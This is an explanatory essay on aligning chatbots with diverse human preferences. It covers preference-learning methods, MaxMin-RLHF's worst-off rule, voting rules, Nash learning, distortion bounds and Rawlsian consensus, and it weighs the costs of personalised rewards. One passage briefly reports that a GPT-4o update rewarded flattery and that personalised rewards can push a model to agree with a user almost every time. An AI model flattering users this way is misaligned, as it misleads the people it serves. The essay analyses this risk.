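Suppose there are only two directions, and they are opposites. If the first gives each of a person's answers a probability of 90%, the second gives each 10%, so their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Because the formula uses an average, more answers make the weights more reliable but never reduce the wrong direction's weight to zero.

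The researchers tested this on simulated users, each with one objective. In the hardest environment, a robot arm worked in a kitchen, and each user wanted one of two, three or four possible tasks. Each cell below gives the share of held-back choices the reward model correctly predicted, then the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task the user wanted.

| Possible tasks | Variational preference learning | New method, labellers identified | New method, labellers anonymous |
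| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 50%, 36% | 100%, 83% | 90%, 33% |
| Three | 51%, 13% | 84%, 80% | 83%, 24% |
| Four | 52%, 10% | 78%, 66% | 72%, 5% |

The anonymous version predicted most choices correctly, yet its robots usually failed. With three tasks, it predicted choices almost as well as the version that knew who had labelled what, but its success rate was less than a third as high. The language experiments by Poddar and colleagues tested only how well their method predicted choices, so good results there may not mean that a model trained with it would behave well. Their method barely beat guessing in the kitchen. Kalra and colleagues link this to a known failure in which z stops carrying information about the user. The robot results come from long tasks, so they are weak evidence of how either method would work in a chatbot.

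### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer with too little data on each person can estimate the preferences of groups instead. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a proof about the effects of using one reward for several groups.

Suppose the larger group in the career example picks the practical response over the empathetic one 90% of the time, and the smaller group does so 20% of the time. The pooled figure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, which is 28 percentage points below the larger group's figure and 42 above the smaller group's. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled figure is the difference between the groups, here 70 points, times the other group's share, so the smaller group is further from it.

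The theorem extends this idea to the trained policy. A group's alignment gap is its score under the policy that suits it best, minus its score under the policy trained on the pooled reward. Both scores include the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result is

gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − s) / β²

where s is the group's share of the population, β is the strength of the penalty, and C depends on the reward model and the policy. The remaining term, ε, measures how much further the group's preferences are from those of some comparison group than any other group's are. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has the largest guaranteed gap. (The outline of the proof squares the difference between rewards, so the bound should probably contain the square of ε(1 − s), but the pattern would be the same.)

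Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward, but the difficulty comes more broadly from giving everyone the same policy. Their own method also produces one policy, so if the groups' ideal policies differ, at least one group must get less than its ideal. The mixed response falls short for both. The method changes how the groups share this loss.

It first sorts labellers into groups by a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

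1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward function for each.
2. Assign each labeller to the function that gives her recorded choices the highest combined probability.
3. Refit each function to the choices of the labellers assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups settle.

The policy then maximises

lowest expected reward of any group − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

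In each round of training, the software finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise it. In the career example, a policy that gives practical advice gives the smaller group an expected reward of 0.1, so training moves the policy towards empathy until the larger group has the lower reward. Choosing randomly between practical and empathetic responses could give both groups at most 0.55. The mixed response gives both 0.6, so training leads to that response if the penalty is weak.

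### Tests of the worst-off rule

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve, since a review can have both qualities.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating labellers from two groups. The sorting procedure put every labeller in the right group after four rounds. The table shows results for one of three pairs of groups. Accuracy is the share of a group's choices that the single reward model predicted. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, favoured the trained policy's response over the original model's.

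| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward, equal groups | 67% | 70% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Worst-off rule | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

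The single reward model failed the smaller group even when the larger group was only twice its size. An ordinary accuracy score, which weights each group by its size, could hide this failure. With a ratio of 10 to 1, that score would be about 69%, as high as with equal groups. Chakraborty and colleagues report 57% because they give the two groups equal weight when averaging their accuracies.

The worst-off rule helped the smaller group without obviously harming the larger one. But the reward functions it used seem to have come from equal numbers of labellers in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. In that comparison, the smaller group gained eight points, on a test of only 50 prompts. The two groups were also simulated by giving GPT-4 two sets of instructions, and real labellers' preferences are less tidy.

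A deeper problem is that the rule has to compare one group's reward with another's. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between a group's rewards, so the labels don't set a common zero point. Adding 1 to all three of the smaller group's benefits in the opening table would change none of its choices. But the larger group would then be worse off whichever response the chatbot gave, so the rule would pick the practical response, which that group likes best. Poddar and colleagues reduce a related problem by replacing each reward with the average chance that the user would prefer that response to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. This puts everyone's scores in the same range, but someone still has to decide that equal scores mean equal benefit.

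The worst-off rule also ignores group size. Suppose a third group, with 1% of users, gets 0 from the practical response, 0.3 from the empathetic one and 0.1 from the mixed one. If the chatbot must always give the same response, the rule now selects the empathetic response, which leaves most users with 0.2.

### Choosing a common rule by vote

Developers can also treat the model's behaviour as a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule openly before training the reward model. In their simplest proposal, members of a jury rank the same responses, the voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking.

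In a more ambitious version, the developer trains a model to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate a response, simulates a representative sample of the public, and combines the predicted ratings into a reward. The chatbot could even write many candidate answers for each prompt, hold a simulated vote, and return the winner. Some voting rules pick several winners, so the chatbot could also present three typical answers to a controversial question.

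The rule for combining scores affects how people answer. Suppose one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The average is 5 if she is honest, but she can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy no rival beats more than half the time, works even when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. In a three-option cycle like this, the method gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against this policy, a rival that always picks A faces B 7/11 of the time and wins by one vote, and faces C 1/11 of the time and loses by seven, so its average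 margin is zero. The same is true of a rival that always picks B or C. The career example has no cycle, and Nash learning picks the practical response.

### How much benefit can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what a training method loses by seeing only comparisons. Its distortion is

best possible average benefit / average benefit the method achieves

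for the population on which the method does worst. Benefits lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(η × (benefit of A − benefit of B))

Because choices are random here, they partly reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose η is 5, and adding a paragraph to an answer benefits 20% of users by 1 point and harms the rest by 0.2. The first group favours the paragraph 99% of the time. The others oppose it only 73% of the time because they don't care much. The paragraph therefore gets 41% of the votes, compared with 20% if everyone chose without error. It still loses, even though adding it would raise the average benefit by 0.04.

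The limit of about η/2 mentioned earlier, which applies to any method that gets one comparison from each user, is more exactly

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

When η is 5, this is 2.53, so for every method there is some population where it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average. Asking more users doesn't remove this limit, because different populations can produce the same votes.

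The methods differ more once the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion remains about η/2, while that of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with η. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no limit based on η. A likely reason is that a policy that can't move all the way to the top response depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, and fitting one reward to a mixed population can get those sizes badly wrong.

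These guarantees apply to the worst-case population, with a single prompt and unlimited comparisons. They don't show how much benefit today's chatbots lose, or that Nash learning would be better for typical users. Average benefit also doesn't measure how the benefit is distributed. In the career example, the practical response has the highest average benefit, although the smaller group gets almost nothing from it.

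### Voting axioms for reward models

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) both study two possible requirements for a fitted reward. Pareto optimality requires the reward to respect every unanimous preference. If the majority's preferences between pairs form a ranking without cycles, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce that ranking.

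Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features can break both rules. Suppose the only feature is warmth, and the practical response scores 0, the mixed one 1 and the empathetic one 2. The reward is the warmth score times some weight, so the empathetic response comes first if the weight is positive and the practical one does if it is negative. The mixed response can't come first even if everybody prefers it.

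Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much such a reward must change to satisfy the axioms. They allow a separate adjustment to each response's reward and look for the smallest total adjustment that works. In the warmth example with a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the mixed response's reward puts it just ahead of the empathetic one.

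But a chatbot writes new responses, for which nobody has calculated an adjustment. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the unadjusted reward for breaking the axioms. On a real dataset that records each labeller's answers, the unadjusted reward from this method broke the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward. They also report a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that replacing weighted sums with polynomials of limited degree doesn't remove the problem. Modern reward models learn their own features, so these results show what can go wrong with limited reward functions more than how current ones behave.

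Nasipuri and colleagues assume that the final ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. It is hard to object to respecting unanimous preferences when labellers understand the question and the choice affects only them. Respecting majority preferences is more controversial. In the career example, it requires ranking the practical response first, which rules out the mixed response that would protect the smaller group.

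### Agreement on principles

John Rawls asked how people with deeply different moral and religious views could live under the same political rules. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each person accepts the shared principles for reasons found within their own view. For example, a Christian, a Kantian and a utilitarian might all support freedom of conscience without agreeing on why it matters.

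This differs from a compromise like the mixed career advice, which gives both groups something but which either would drop if it could have its own way. Rawls wanted principles that people would keep supporting even if their group became powerful enough to impose its own. A ban on chatbots helping someone plan a bank robbery could have that kind of support, because people who disagree about what makes robbery wrong can still endorse the ban.

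Preference labels are poor evidence of consensus on a common rule because they don't record reasons. If 90 per cent of labellers prefer a refusal, they might share a principle, dislike the other response's tone or be following a habit learned from the labelling instructions. Developers would have to ask people whether they accept the rule itself, and whether they would still accept it when it goes against them.

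The consensus may also cover too little to settle many cases. People who agree that a forum should delete threats may still disagree about the sentence that blames immigrants. The developer then needs another way to decide, such as a vote or a rule that protects the worst-off, and some people will reasonably think the result is wrong.

### The costs of tailoring

Data on any one person's preferences are scarce. A typical PRISM participant had only six conversations, while Kalra and colleagues used 30 comparisons to adapt to each new kind of user. Variational preference learning needs less data from each new user because it learns from everyone how preferences vary, then places the new user among those patterns. It will probably work poorly for someone who fits none of them. For simple matters of style, a user can say "keep it short", which needs no stored profile and is easy to change.

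A method that doesn't collect demographic data can still reveal sensitive information. If members of a religion tend to choose similar answers about family life, an encoder could give a new member a similar z without any data on her faith. Removing names from the training data, as Kalra and colleagues do, protects the original labellers more than the new user, whose answers the system still needs. The worst-off rule and common rules can be applied without identifying a user's group.

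A reward fitted to one person's choices can also reinforce her existing views. Suppose a user is shown pairs of answers and, 80% of the time, picks the one that agrees with her. Training exaggerates her preference just as it exaggerates a majority's lead, so with β at 0.1 the optimal personalised policy would agree with her almost every time, even though she sometimes chose to be challenged and might have valued it. The GPT-4o update showed that user feedback can reward flattery even without personalised models. The personalisation experiments described here didn't follow people over time, so they can't show whether users' views would harden.

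Conitzer and colleagues raise concerns about building separate AI systems for separate groups. They compare it to friends who disagree about where to eat. Splitting up may satisfy everyone's taste, but it can also divide people who would have been happy to compromise. Some institutions can't split, such as a national government that wants one system for all its citizens. Separate systems with different goals may also conflict.

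Groups are hard to define as well. Chakraborty and colleagues' sorting procedure requires the developer to choose the number of groups, and that choice can change who counts as worst off. The 40% who favour empathy might include some who always want it and others who want it only after losing a job. The procedure could also put people with the same values in different groups because they read the word "helpful" differently.

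### Limits that apply to everyone

A model has the most reason to follow a person's preferences when the results mainly affect that person. For example, whether career advice opens with sympathy should be largely up to the user. But a plan for a bank robbery affects the people in the bank, so the user's liking for detailed plans shouldn't count in favour of providing one.

A personalised reward doesn't make this distinction unless the developer builds it in. Someone who wanted dangerous help could answer the opening questions as a user who rarely prefers refusals would. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse when it is uncertain about a user's preferences. That might help with ambiguous requests, but a would-be robber's preferences may be clear.

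A safer design would apply the common rules first, then use the personal reward to choose among the responses that pass. The rules have to work as a threshold, because a strong personal preference could outweigh a safety score. The personal reward could still shape how the chatbot refuses, since one user may want an explanation and another a single sentence.

A common rule can also take account of a person's circumstances. The safe dose of a medicine may depend on a patient's weight, age and other drugs, and a chatbot should use those facts if she provides them. But it shouldn't recommend a higher dose just because she tends to prefer confident answers.
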